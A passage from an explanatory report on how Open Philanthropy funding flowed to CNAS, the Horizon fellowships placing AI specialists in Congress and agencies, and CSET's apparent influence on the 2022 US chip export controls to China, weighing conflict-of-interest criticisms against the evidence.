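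CNAS's more recent work presents safety as a way to help the United States compete. Danzig's 2018 report was subtitled "Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority". *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Janet Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers, was subtitled "Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership". In May 2026, before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, a CNAS (2026) commentary urged him to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and to have working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations. It described this as a way to demonstrate American strength. The policy resembles Danzig's, but he had argued that strength does not prevent accidents.

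### The other donors

CNAS lists its donors by donation range. The totals in the table below use the lowest amount in each range for the year to September 2024, so the true totals are higher.

| Source | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Cisco and Qualcomm | $1,750,000 |
| Northrop Grumman, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Leidos, Booz Allen Hamilton and Leonardo | $1,100,000 |
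| US government agencies, mostly in the Pentagon | $950,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| Eight foreign governments, led by Japan and Taiwan | $300,000 |

The donor bands don't show how large Open Philanthropy's share was. The top band, for gifts of $500,000 and above, includes Open Philanthropy, Amazon, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman and four others. Tax filings give exact figures for foundations. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which compiles the filings, lists payments from Good Ventures to CNAS of $1.53 million in 2023 and $1.92 million in 2024 for AI policy and governance. Those two payments made Good Ventures the largest foundation donor recorded since 2019, ahead of Smith Richardson, which gave $2.1 million in 13 grants.

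A few smaller donors to CNAS share some of Open Philanthropy's outlook or receive money from it. CSET gave CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999 that year, and Longview's nuclear weapons fund gave at least $50,000.

Contractors still gave more over a longer period. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker*, updated in March 2026, lists at least $8.1 million from Pentagon contractors to CNAS since 2019, along with at least $4.9 million from the US government and $3.2 million from foreign governments.

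Danzig's two grants and the funding for the working group were small for CNAS, which has annual revenue of about $14 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, citing its 2024 tax filing. The 2022 award was substantial, averaging $1.7 million a year, or about an eighth of that revenue. CNAS spent $1.8 million on its entire Technology and National Security Program in fiscal 2024, according to Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc*. The award may therefore have paid for most of its work on AI, though CNAS may have spent some of the money in other programs.

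### The conflict-of-interest criticism

In February 2021, Brett Heinz and Erica Jung criticized CNAS's income from arms makers, oil companies and foreign governments in a report for the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that scrutinizes government appointees. Their main example was a 2018 CNAS report that suggested the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers. The CNAS report did not mention that Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21, was one of CNAS's largest donors. Heinz and Jung estimated that the purchase would be worth $33 billion to $49 billion to the company, according to the Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021).

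They also returned to the $250,000 study for the United Arab Emirates. CNAS later published some of the study's findings in a public report that urged Washington to loosen limits on drone exports, without disclosing who had paid for the original. The Emirati ambassador had praised the study as likely to "help push the debate in the right direction".

Heinz added an example from energy policy in Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine. In 2015 a CNAS report recommended ending the ban on crude oil exports, and Flournoy testified to the Senate in favor of ending it. BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell were all donors and had all lobbied on the ban, but CNAS did not disclose this in the report or the testimony.

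Heinz left open whether companies give to CNAS because it already agrees with them or whether their donations lead it to agree. He argued that without proper disclosure "it is easy to think the worst". Flournoy had said in 2014 that "every funder has intent" and that a think tank must keep the resulting bias out of its analysis.

CNAS replied to Heinz that it takes no institutional positions, follows its intellectual independence policy on all research and publishes its list of donors. The policy has some force, because CNAS accepts each gift on the written condition that it keeps full control over anything the money pays for. CNAS also promises in the same guidelines to use donors' funds "in accordance with their wishes", which can be consistent with independence if the donor chooses the subject and the author chooses the conclusion. But the choice of subject matters too, and companies in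 the corporate partnership program can make their interests known at private briefings and seminars with security leaders. CNAS did not address the complaint that readers of the B-21 report would not have learned from it about Northrop's money.

The Intercept (2021) found that public descriptions of Pentagon contracts with think tanks are almost always vague. The public description of Open Philanthropy's largest grant to CNAS is also vague, though less so. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* describes the $5.1 million award in one sentence, as support for work on AI policy and governance, and adds that the amount was updated in April 2024. It does not give the original figure or the reason for the change. Open Philanthropy published more about the $260,000 it gave for Danzig's manuscript.

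### What a small grant can change

In 2018 CNAS published both Danzig's warning about the pursuit of superiority and the recommendation to buy more bombers. CNAS takes no positions of its own, so neither author had to respond to the other. A donor can therefore add a viewpoint to such an institution for little money. Danzig's work was funded by two grants totaling $660,352, a low price for a former Navy secretary with an audience at IARPA and DARPA. But a donor cannot, for that amount, make the rest of the institution consider the new viewpoint when it writes about bombers.

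The small grants also funded work that did not threaten CNAS's other donors. Northrop Grumman loses little if the United States and China agree on how to test autonomous weapons, and a Pentagon agency may welcome the advice. CNAS could therefore accept money from all of them without disappointing any, which probably explains why the grants fit in smoothly better than any skill in the grantmaking does.

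The 2022 grant, which ran for three years and ended in mid-2025, may instead have put pressure on the program's analysts. A program that gets most of its budget from one foundation can hire analysts whom no contractor would have paid for, but those analysts have reason to worry about renewal when the grant ends. CNAS's other income protects the institution from that pressure better than it protects the program.

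A recommendation that went against another donor's interests would be stronger evidence of what the grants changed. Limits on chip exports are the obvious example, since Nvidia, Qualcomm and the Semiconductor Industry Association each gave CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999 in the year to September 2024.

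## The Horizon fellowships in Congress, agencies and think tanks

Open Philanthropy paid CSET, RAND and CNAS to advise the government from outside, and since 2022 it has also helped pay for specialists to work in government through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon, a nonprofit, recruits people who know AI or biotechnology, teaches them how policymaking works, and pays them while they work for a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

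Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, got the idea while recruiting for CSET in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that many people who understood the technology were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to direct the technical people to training, but few programs existed. Open Philanthropy, which had got to know him through CSET, agreed to host a trial fellowship because he had never run a nonprofit and did not yet have one. He says he ran the trial independently. After one round of fellows, he launched Horizon as a separate organization.

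### From application to placement

Applicants answer written questions, sit for interviews, give references and complete a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but do not need policy experience. Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes what happens next.

1. From January to March, fellows train part time and remotely, so they can keep their jobs. They study the mechanics of the federal government and practice writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy.
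2. In April and May, fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Nearly all find a host.
3. From the summer, they work full time for the host, which supervises and directs them, while Horizon pays their salaries. Junior fellows stay for six months and others for a year, with the possibility of a second term.

Fellows apply to work in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank, but junior fellows can work only at think tanks. In 2026 Horizon added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who can quickly start work on AI security in the executive branch, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). Base salaries have risen steeply.

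| Level | 2023 | 2027 cohort | Rapid Response, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $78,000 | Not offered |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $130,000 | $170,000 to over $200,000 |
| Senior fellow | Not offered | $190,000 or more | $250,000 or more |

In 2023 Zwetsloot said Horizon kept pay moderate because it wanted people who would later accept government salaries, and high pay might attract people who would not. The Rapid Response salaries fit poorly with that reasoning. The defense of them is that the program is meant to recruit experienced people for urgent work, not to start careers.

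The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and was training another 35, its largest cohort so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported fellows at the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Horizon lists further placements at the State Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

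The spread across parties is good evidence that Horizon has no partisan agenda. It is weaker evidence that Horizon has no agenda on AI, because neither worry about catastrophic risk nor support for limits on chip exports to China divides neatly by party.

Horizon describes its field as emerging technology, but most fellows specialize in AI or biotechnology, the two technologies that Open Philanthropy considered most likely to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 one fellow worked on space. Congress also has its own reasons to want help with AI and biotechnology.

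Horizon reports that more than 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, put the figure at 100 percent. Neither figure measures how many would have gone into policy anyway. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, who all felt that Horizon had affected their decision, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. If the effect is real, it may be the program's most important, since Horizon pays for a year or two and the government or another employer pays for the rest of the career.

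### Who pays Horizon

Open Philanthropy's $2.9 million in seed funding supported the 2022 class. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. At the 2027 rates, an ordinary fellow costs up to $153,000 a year in salary, stipends and moving expenses. At that maximum, $11.8 million would cover about 77 years of fellows' work, before staff and training costs.

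Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had always planned for Open Philanthropy to be one funder among several, and that Horizon now had to raise money widely. Its other early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that the two largest payments it received for 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose "HEALTH", and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both charities manage donor-advised funds, and the filings name the charity but not the person who recommended the grant. These records therefore don't show whether Horizon became less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024 or received their money through donor-advised funds.

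Horizon's fundraising policy requires it to refuse donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes, such as a chipmaker hoping to defeat a bill. The policy would still allow funding from a foundation that wants more people in government who understand AI and expects them to take its risks seriously.

### IPA assignments and the rules of Congress

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 could account for Horizon's placements in federal agencies, but not for those in congressional offices. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, October 2023), attributed both kinds of placement to the Act, as the Washington Examiner did later.

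The act, as codified in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, defines a "Federal agency" as an executive agency, a military department, a federal court or one of several named bodies. Some of these bodies serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but the list does not include the offices of senators, representatives or committees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, may add "other similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office has little in common with the Library of Congress.

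Under the act, the head of an executive branch agency may bring in someone from a state or local government, a university, a federally funded research center or certain nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. The agency head must decide that the work concerns and will benefit both organizations. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.

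The agency can put the visitor on its own payroll or accept them on detail, in which case the home employer keeps paying them and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the pay. When Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House, for example, the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, according to the Washington Examiner. An IPA assignment alone therefore does not show that a donor is paying for an official.

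People on detail also count as federal employees under several criminal laws on conflicts of interest. One of them, section 208 of the criminal code, bars officials from working on matters in which they or their employer have a financial interest, but it does not cover the investments of the employer's donors. A Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department would have to avoid a decision that affected Horizon's finances, but not one that affected a company in which a Horizon donor held shares.

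Fellows in Congress are subject to House and Senate ethics rules. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, quotes both sets of rules in its 2018 investigation, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

| Where the fellow works | Limit on the work | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Federal conflict-of-interest laws | No complete central record |
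| Senate | Nothing related to the interest of the company or industry that pays | Paper forms, kept in a Senate office |
| House | Nothing that benefits the sponsor, directly or indirectly | None |

Senate fellows must report the amount and source of their pay, but the Senate enforces this rule badly. POGO found that about 14 percent of the 442 reports that fellows filed from April 2016 to July 2018 did not name the source. The Senate also does not require organizations that run fellowships to disclose their own funders, so a fellow can comply fully by naming Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

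Executive branch records are also incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2022 that OPM did not know how often agencies used the program, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff*.

### Older programs and Eric Schmidt's money

Outside groups were paying for congressional staff long before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) lists fellows going back to 1973. More than 30 partner organizations, mostly scientific societies, choose and pay many of these fellows, and AAAS helps place them. The Project On Government Oversight compared AAAS's directory with Senate records and found that only 30 percent of fellows placed in the Senate from 2008 to 2018 had filed both required forms.

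POGO's clearest example of a conflict of interest involved one of those partners, the American Nuclear Society. In 2016 its fellow Benjamin Reinke worked on a major energy bill for the Senate energy committee while receiving $60,000 from the society. The bill would have let national laboratories host tests of privately funded reactors, which the society favored. The society told POGO that it kept an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows. Horizon describes its arrangement similarly, but it has no comparable list of legislative goals.

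TechCongress is closer to Horizon in subject. In January 2026, after three weeks of orientation, it sent 16 fellows to Capitol Hill for a year (TechCongress, 2026). It works only with Congress, and its fellows have wide portfolios. One, with a Tennessee congressman, covers space, cybersecurity, energy and education, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Another handles AI, antitrust and surveillance for the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee. The two programs cooperate, and Horizon's fellows attended the TechCongress launch event.

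Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, used IPA assignments more directly. Politico reported in 2022 that he was helping to fund his associates' jobs in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Horizon, by contrast, takes open applications and leaves the final choice to the host. Critics of Horizon are often thinking of something like Schmidt's arrangement, in which a rich person with a stake in technology pays for people he already knows to work in the office that writes technology policy.

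### The October 2023 investigation

On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation "How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington". It found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then relying on three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, in his inquiry into how the government should regulate AI. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licenses for AI developers. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security.

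Politico called the fellows part of an influence network pushing Washington to focus on the long-term dangers of AI. Critics feared that this focus would delay rules on present harms, and that those rules would constrain technology companies sooner. They also suspected that rules aimed at risky AI would help the leading companies by limiting competition. Open Philanthropy told Politico that rules for the most advanced models would be a burden on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not on smaller developers with less dangerous systems.

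The placements are well documented, and it matters that fellows from one program worked in the offices of all three senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Lazzaro goes too far in describing this as "covertly" wielding influence, because Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows and their work, where the Washington Examiner found two of its examples. A better complaint is that a voter reading a senator's bill cannot easily learn that a fellow helped to write it, or who paid the fellow.

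The investigation also could not show that any senator had changed position because of a fellow. The fellows had arrived recently, and senators who had already decided to work on AI had the most reason to ask for one, so the selection explanation applies here too, with the hosts doing the selecting.

### Senator Cruz's letters

On July 1, 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* announced the inquiry, which targeted the staffing behind President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks.

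In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. In his letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz suspected that unreported IPA staff had done the work. He cited Politico's investigation for the concern that fellows were shaping policy for their organizations' funders, and a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside to suppress competition.

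Cruz asked Commerce for four things by July 15:

- a list of everyone working there through the IPA or similar programs, with their duties and written agreements;
- the number of people hired for AI work since October 2023, and what they did;
- the number of existing employees who had taken on AI work in addition to their other duties;
- the number whom the department had moved to AI full time.

Commerce had not answered earlier inquiries from the committee's staff, according to the letter. The committee's announcement came out before the deadline, so it contains no replies.

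The last two requests suggest a simpler explanation, that agencies reassigned people they already employed. Cruz acknowledged this possibility and phrased his main accusation as something that "may be" happening. His evidence for the conclusion about AI companies was weaker. The letter does not name a company that paid a fellow's salary. It names two wealthy individuals, Schmidt and Moskovitz, and two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees may favor a company, but Zwetsloot pointed out that some are among the companies' sharper critics.

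Cruz had a stronger case on transparency, where the Government Accountability Office had already found the same problem. His first request, for names, duties and agreements, would have produced a much better record than OPM's. Congress could apply the same standard to itself. The House collected no information about its outside-paid fellows when POGO examined it. The Senate Commerce Committee appears on Horizon's list of past hosts, although the list does not say whether the fellow worked for Republicans or Democrats. Cruz had also said, according to Founders Pledge, that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, which supports the case for outside expertise.

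### Whether the fellows have a conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was placing its staff in Congress, where they might write laws about AI, and called this a conflict of interest. POGO had made a broader argument earlier in Stretton's testimony to a House committee, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*. The group accepted that fellows are useful to understaffed offices, but objected to fellowships that a sponsor funds to push a policy view or to build relationships for later advocacy. It argued that even the appearance of a conflict damages public trust.

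Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that hosts direct all of the fellows' work. It also said that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and that some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

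Stretton's description fits Horizon poorly in one respect, because Horizon is a charity funded mainly by a philanthropist and is not part of the AI industry. The ethics rules also give critics little support. The Senate rule concerns the interests of a "company or industry", and the House rule concerns benefits to the sponsor. Horizon would gain nothing obvious from an export control bill. Open Philanthropy cared about AI policy, but that is not a financial interest, and neither rule was written with such a donor in mind. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic makes the question of financial interest harder.

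Horizon's strongest argument is that host offices are in charge of the fellows. A senator who dislikes a fellow's advice can ignore it or end the placement. But Horizon exists because few people in Congress understand AI, and an office without that expertise will have trouble noticing when its only expert has left something out. A range of views among the fellows would reduce this problem, but the evidence for one comes mostly from Horizon and an anonymous source who seems friendly to it. Horizon could strengthen its case by publishing an anonymous survey of its alumni's views on AI risk.

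While a Horizon fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, Banks's office helped draft letters questioning Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but Banks's office did not respond. Horizon's website gives more detail about the work of other fellows. One profile describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and another describes a data scientist at the Commerce Department's export control bureau who studied whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

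POGO's own congressional fellowship, which ran in 2018 and 2019, had stricter rules. POGO published each fellow's stipend and supervising office, asked finalists to disclose their affiliations, and limited its conversations with fellows to matters such as pay and paperwork. Fellows sometimes had to sell assets or withdraw from certain work. Zwetsloot says Horizon occasionally checks in with its fellows about careers and professional support. Those check-ins are compatible with most of POGO's rules. Horizon could also publish who pays for each fellowship with little difficulty.

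### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

The critics in Politico's investigation also argued that, regardless of anyone's finances, Congress may neglect harms that are already happening, such as discrimination by automated systems, if experts who worry about catastrophe fill the offices that write AI laws. This argument holds only if the funding spreads concern about catastrophe and that concern takes attention away from other problems.

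Critics can point to *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which describes how people influenced by effective altruism built a community around AI safety. The paper argues that the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce each other. Members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. Horizon partly fits this description because it gives career advice and moves people into policy, though it also recruits people with no connection to the movement. The study explains how a set of ideas can gain influence in Washington, but it did not measure whether other ideas lost influence as a result.

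Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second requirement on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI that stressed catastrophic dangers, present harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants more in any case.

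This survey of the public is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which fear of one danger drives out fear of another, but it does not measure legislators' attention. A person can worry about both biased hiring software and rogue AI, but a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a staff member who spends a month on licenses for advanced models has a month less for hiring software. A better test would compare the hearings, bills and staff time of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that did not, before and after the fellows arrived.

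The fellows' work only partly supports the charge. Some of it concerned catastrophic risk, but Zwetsloot also mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on the government's free COVID test program. Fellows also give an office staff it would not otherwise have had, so it could take up advanced AI without dropping other work. That argument is weaker for committee hearings, because extra staff do not let a committee hold more of them.

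Outside money has also supported work on present harms. Cruz complained that the White House science office had an "aggressive agenda" on algorithmic discrimination while Schmidt was paying for some of its staff. He thought privately funded staff were making the government do too much about such harms, whereas the critics cited by Politico thought they would distract it from them.

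## Restrictions on chip exports to China

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licenses to export the best AI chips, and the machines that make advanced chips, to China. It intended to refuse most of these licenses. CSET researchers had recommended controls on the machines since 2020, and two members of the center's founding team had since gone to work at the White House. Critics of Open Philanthropy see this sequence as a case of philanthropic money shaping federal policy. The rule resembles CSET's advice in many details but departs from it on two important points.

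### Why chips are a chokepoint

Chips calculate with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Smaller transistors make a chip faster and cheaper to run. Training an advanced AI model takes so much calculation that using older chips is far too expensive. Engineers label each generation of chips by a size in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter.

Each generation of chips also needs a more expensive factory, so most companies have dropped out. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted 94 companies with actual or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, the newest size in 1999. They counted only three at 5 nm, the newest size in 2020: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A factory for the best chips cost more than $10 billion. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published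 the paper, and Saif Khan was a research fellow at CSET.

Chipmaking machines account for up to 80 percent of the cost of building a chip factory. The most important are photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. In 2020 only the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold machines that could do this in volume at 90 nm or below, and only ASML sold the extreme ultraviolet machines that 5 nm chips require. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had more than 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and Chinese companies had about 2 percent. Khan called such products chokepoints, meaning that China needs them to make advanced chips and can get them only from the United States and its allies.

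Chipmaking machines are also much easier to control than chips. They are room-sized, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install, and Khan knew of no case in which a Chinese buyer had diverted one. Smugglers can hide chips inside ordinary computer equipment. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

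### CSET's advice: withhold the machines, sell the chips

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), CSET's main policy brief on the subject, proposed in January 2021 that the United States and its allies deny China chipmaking machines but keep selling it most chips. The reasoning for this began with the Brookings paper.

1. Without foreign machines, materials and design software, China cannot make advanced chips and has to import them.
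2. Because China imports them, the exporting countries can refuse particular buyers, such as the armed forces, a surveillance agency or a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons.
3. As long as Chinese companies can buy foreign chips for peaceful purposes, they have little reason to buy from Chinese factories, which therefore stay behind.

Khan and Flynn estimated that controls on chipmaking machines would cut China's share of the world's chip production capacity from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent. Adjusted for chip quality, its share would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent.

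The 2021 brief compared several possible thresholds for the restrictions. A stricter threshold would leave China with worse chips, but the toolmakers would lose more business.

| Deny machines for chips at or below | Cost of using the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment market affected (2021 projection) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times as much | $9.6 billion |
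| 28 nm | 13 times as much | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times as much | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | Less than twice as much | None |

Khan called 45 nm the boldest choice but thought 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer. China already had many 40 nm production lines, so a 45 nm threshold would have done little to limit its supply of such chips. At 16 nm it had very little capacity and, in Khan's judgment, little prospect of making its own machines soon.

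The brief recommended that officials refuse licenses by default, because case-by-case review typically ended in approval. Existing factories in China owned by American or allied companies would be able to keep buying, provided they followed the rules on chips. Its most important condition was that a product should be controlled only if China could not make it and all the countries that did make it controlled it together. Khan warned that broad controls by the United States alone could send its chip industry into decline, since even a slow licensing process would push customers toward foreign suppliers. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* condensed the advice into a page, naming the Netherlands and Japan as partners for machines and South Korea and Taiwan for chips.

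The brief addressed the danger of an arms race, Open Philanthropy's main worry about security policy in 2019, but attributed it to a different cause. Open Philanthropy had blamed the single-minded pursuit of superiority, chiefly in Washington. Khan feared that China, once it could make its own advanced chips, might deploy new weapons in ways that started a race, and proposed to prevent this by preserving an American and allied advantage. AI accidents play almost no part in the argument, which a defense official could accept without having heard of Open Philanthropy's concerns. The closest the executive summary comes to mentioning accidents is a statement that control over chips would let democracies ensure that new technologies are developed "safely and ethically".

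### The rule of October 7, 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains why the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, restricted chip exports to China. According to the bureau, China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. The bureau also said that Beijing had worked to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, so sellers could no longer tell which products would end up in weapons. None of these reasons concerns AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. The bureau considered the matter urgent enough to put the rule into effect before taking public comments.

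The table shows the rule alongside CSET's advice. Some details come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

| Subject | CSET's advice, 2020–2021 | October 2022 rule | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for Chinese-owned factories | Presume refusal | Presumption of denial | Yes |
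| Threshold for processors | 28 or 16 nm preferred | 16 or 14 nm and below | Close |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt existing ones, with conditions | Case-by-case review | Partial |
| Supercomputers | Controls on Chinese supercomputing centers | New license requirements | Yes |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control as an option | New rules that extend US jurisdiction | Yes |
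| Foreign staff of US chip companies | Narrow, quick licensing | No license needed under the new chip control | Yes |
| Advanced chips for civilian buyers | Keep selling | License required, usually refused | No |
| Allies | Act together | United States acted first, after consulting allies | No |

Much of this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. "Presumption of denial", for example, is a standard phrase in export licensing that anyone who wanted a strict license rule would probably have used. The thresholds are more specific, but they correspond to a change in how engineers build transistors, which the bureau's own engineers would have known about.

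Khan and Flynn wanted chip sales to China to continue so that Chinese factories would lack customers. The rule cut off the best chips as well as the machines, which made the factories' work harder but also gave them a protected market. The bureau itself called the control "unilateral", and the brief objected to acting alone mainly where other suppliers existed. For AI chips, the rule did not conflict much with the brief, because American companies dominated that market. Acting alone mattered more for machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken the business. The Netherlands and Japan added controls of their own in 2023.

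These departures from CSET's advice would be odd if CSET had written the rule. Officials may have rejected part of that advice, or the center's alumni may have changed their minds after 2021. The rule's stated concern about military-civil fusion suggests a reason, because end-use checks like those Khan favored work badly if nobody can tell who the end user is.

### Matheny, Buchanan and the monthly reimbursement

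Jason Matheny went from CSET to the White House in March 2021 and recruited Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI project. Matheny left in June 2022, four months before the rule. Buchanan's role in the Biden administration's chip restrictions is better documented. The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of them, according to the Washington Examiner.

In April 2026 the newspaper reported on documents about Buchanan's appointment that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had used an IPA assignment, which lets an agency borrow someone from a university. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

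The claim that donors paid for this policymaking is therefore not literally true. Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, and Georgetown advanced the money for a few weeks at a time. But Open Philanthropy funded nearly all of CSET, where Matheny and Buchanan worked together for two years and where Khan wrote the chip papers. A donor can influence policy without paying officials by funding the place from which the White House recruits them. Still, Buchanan was already a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity when the center opened, and might have been an obvious candidate without it.

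Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said he had worked his whole career to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI and that the technology is safe. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. This is a good answer to the charge that a donor directed him. It does not explain why the White House had people with his views to choose from, but that complaint concerns donors' influence on the supply of experts, for which he is hardly to blame.

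### What would show that CSET caused the rule

The policy also had origins outside CSET. The Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping an extreme ultraviolet machine to China in 2019, before Khan's papers were published. The United States and its allies already required licenses for photolithography machines that could make chips at 45 nm or below, although they usually granted them. In the months before October 2022, Commerce had also restricted individual companies' sales of advanced chips. In a report on semiconductors, CNAS urged Washington to work with allies to deepen controls on manufacturing equipment, although CNAS was also an Open Philanthropy grantee.

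Several kinds of evidence would settle the matter better than a comparison of texts:

- early drafts of the rule, with the names of those who wrote or amended them, including any other CSET alumni;
- memos from Commerce or the National Security Council that cite CSET's figures or thresholds;
- anything Buchanan wrote on chip exports before CSET existed, which would help to separate selection from influence;
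- proposals from career staff at Commerce or the Pentagon that predate 2021;
- testimony from officials with no tie to CSET about what persuaded them.

A document explaining why officials dropped the exemption for civilian chip sales would be the most informative. A Freedom of Information Act request produced Buchanan's employment papers, but agencies can withhold records of their internal deliberations, so the drafts may stay private for years.

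In October 2023, the month Commerce tightened the controls, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that the organization's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. As RAND's president, he had an interest in telling his staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could describe anything from a minor contribution to a decisive one. But he was in a position to know, and he was speaking privately.

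### One measure, two reasons

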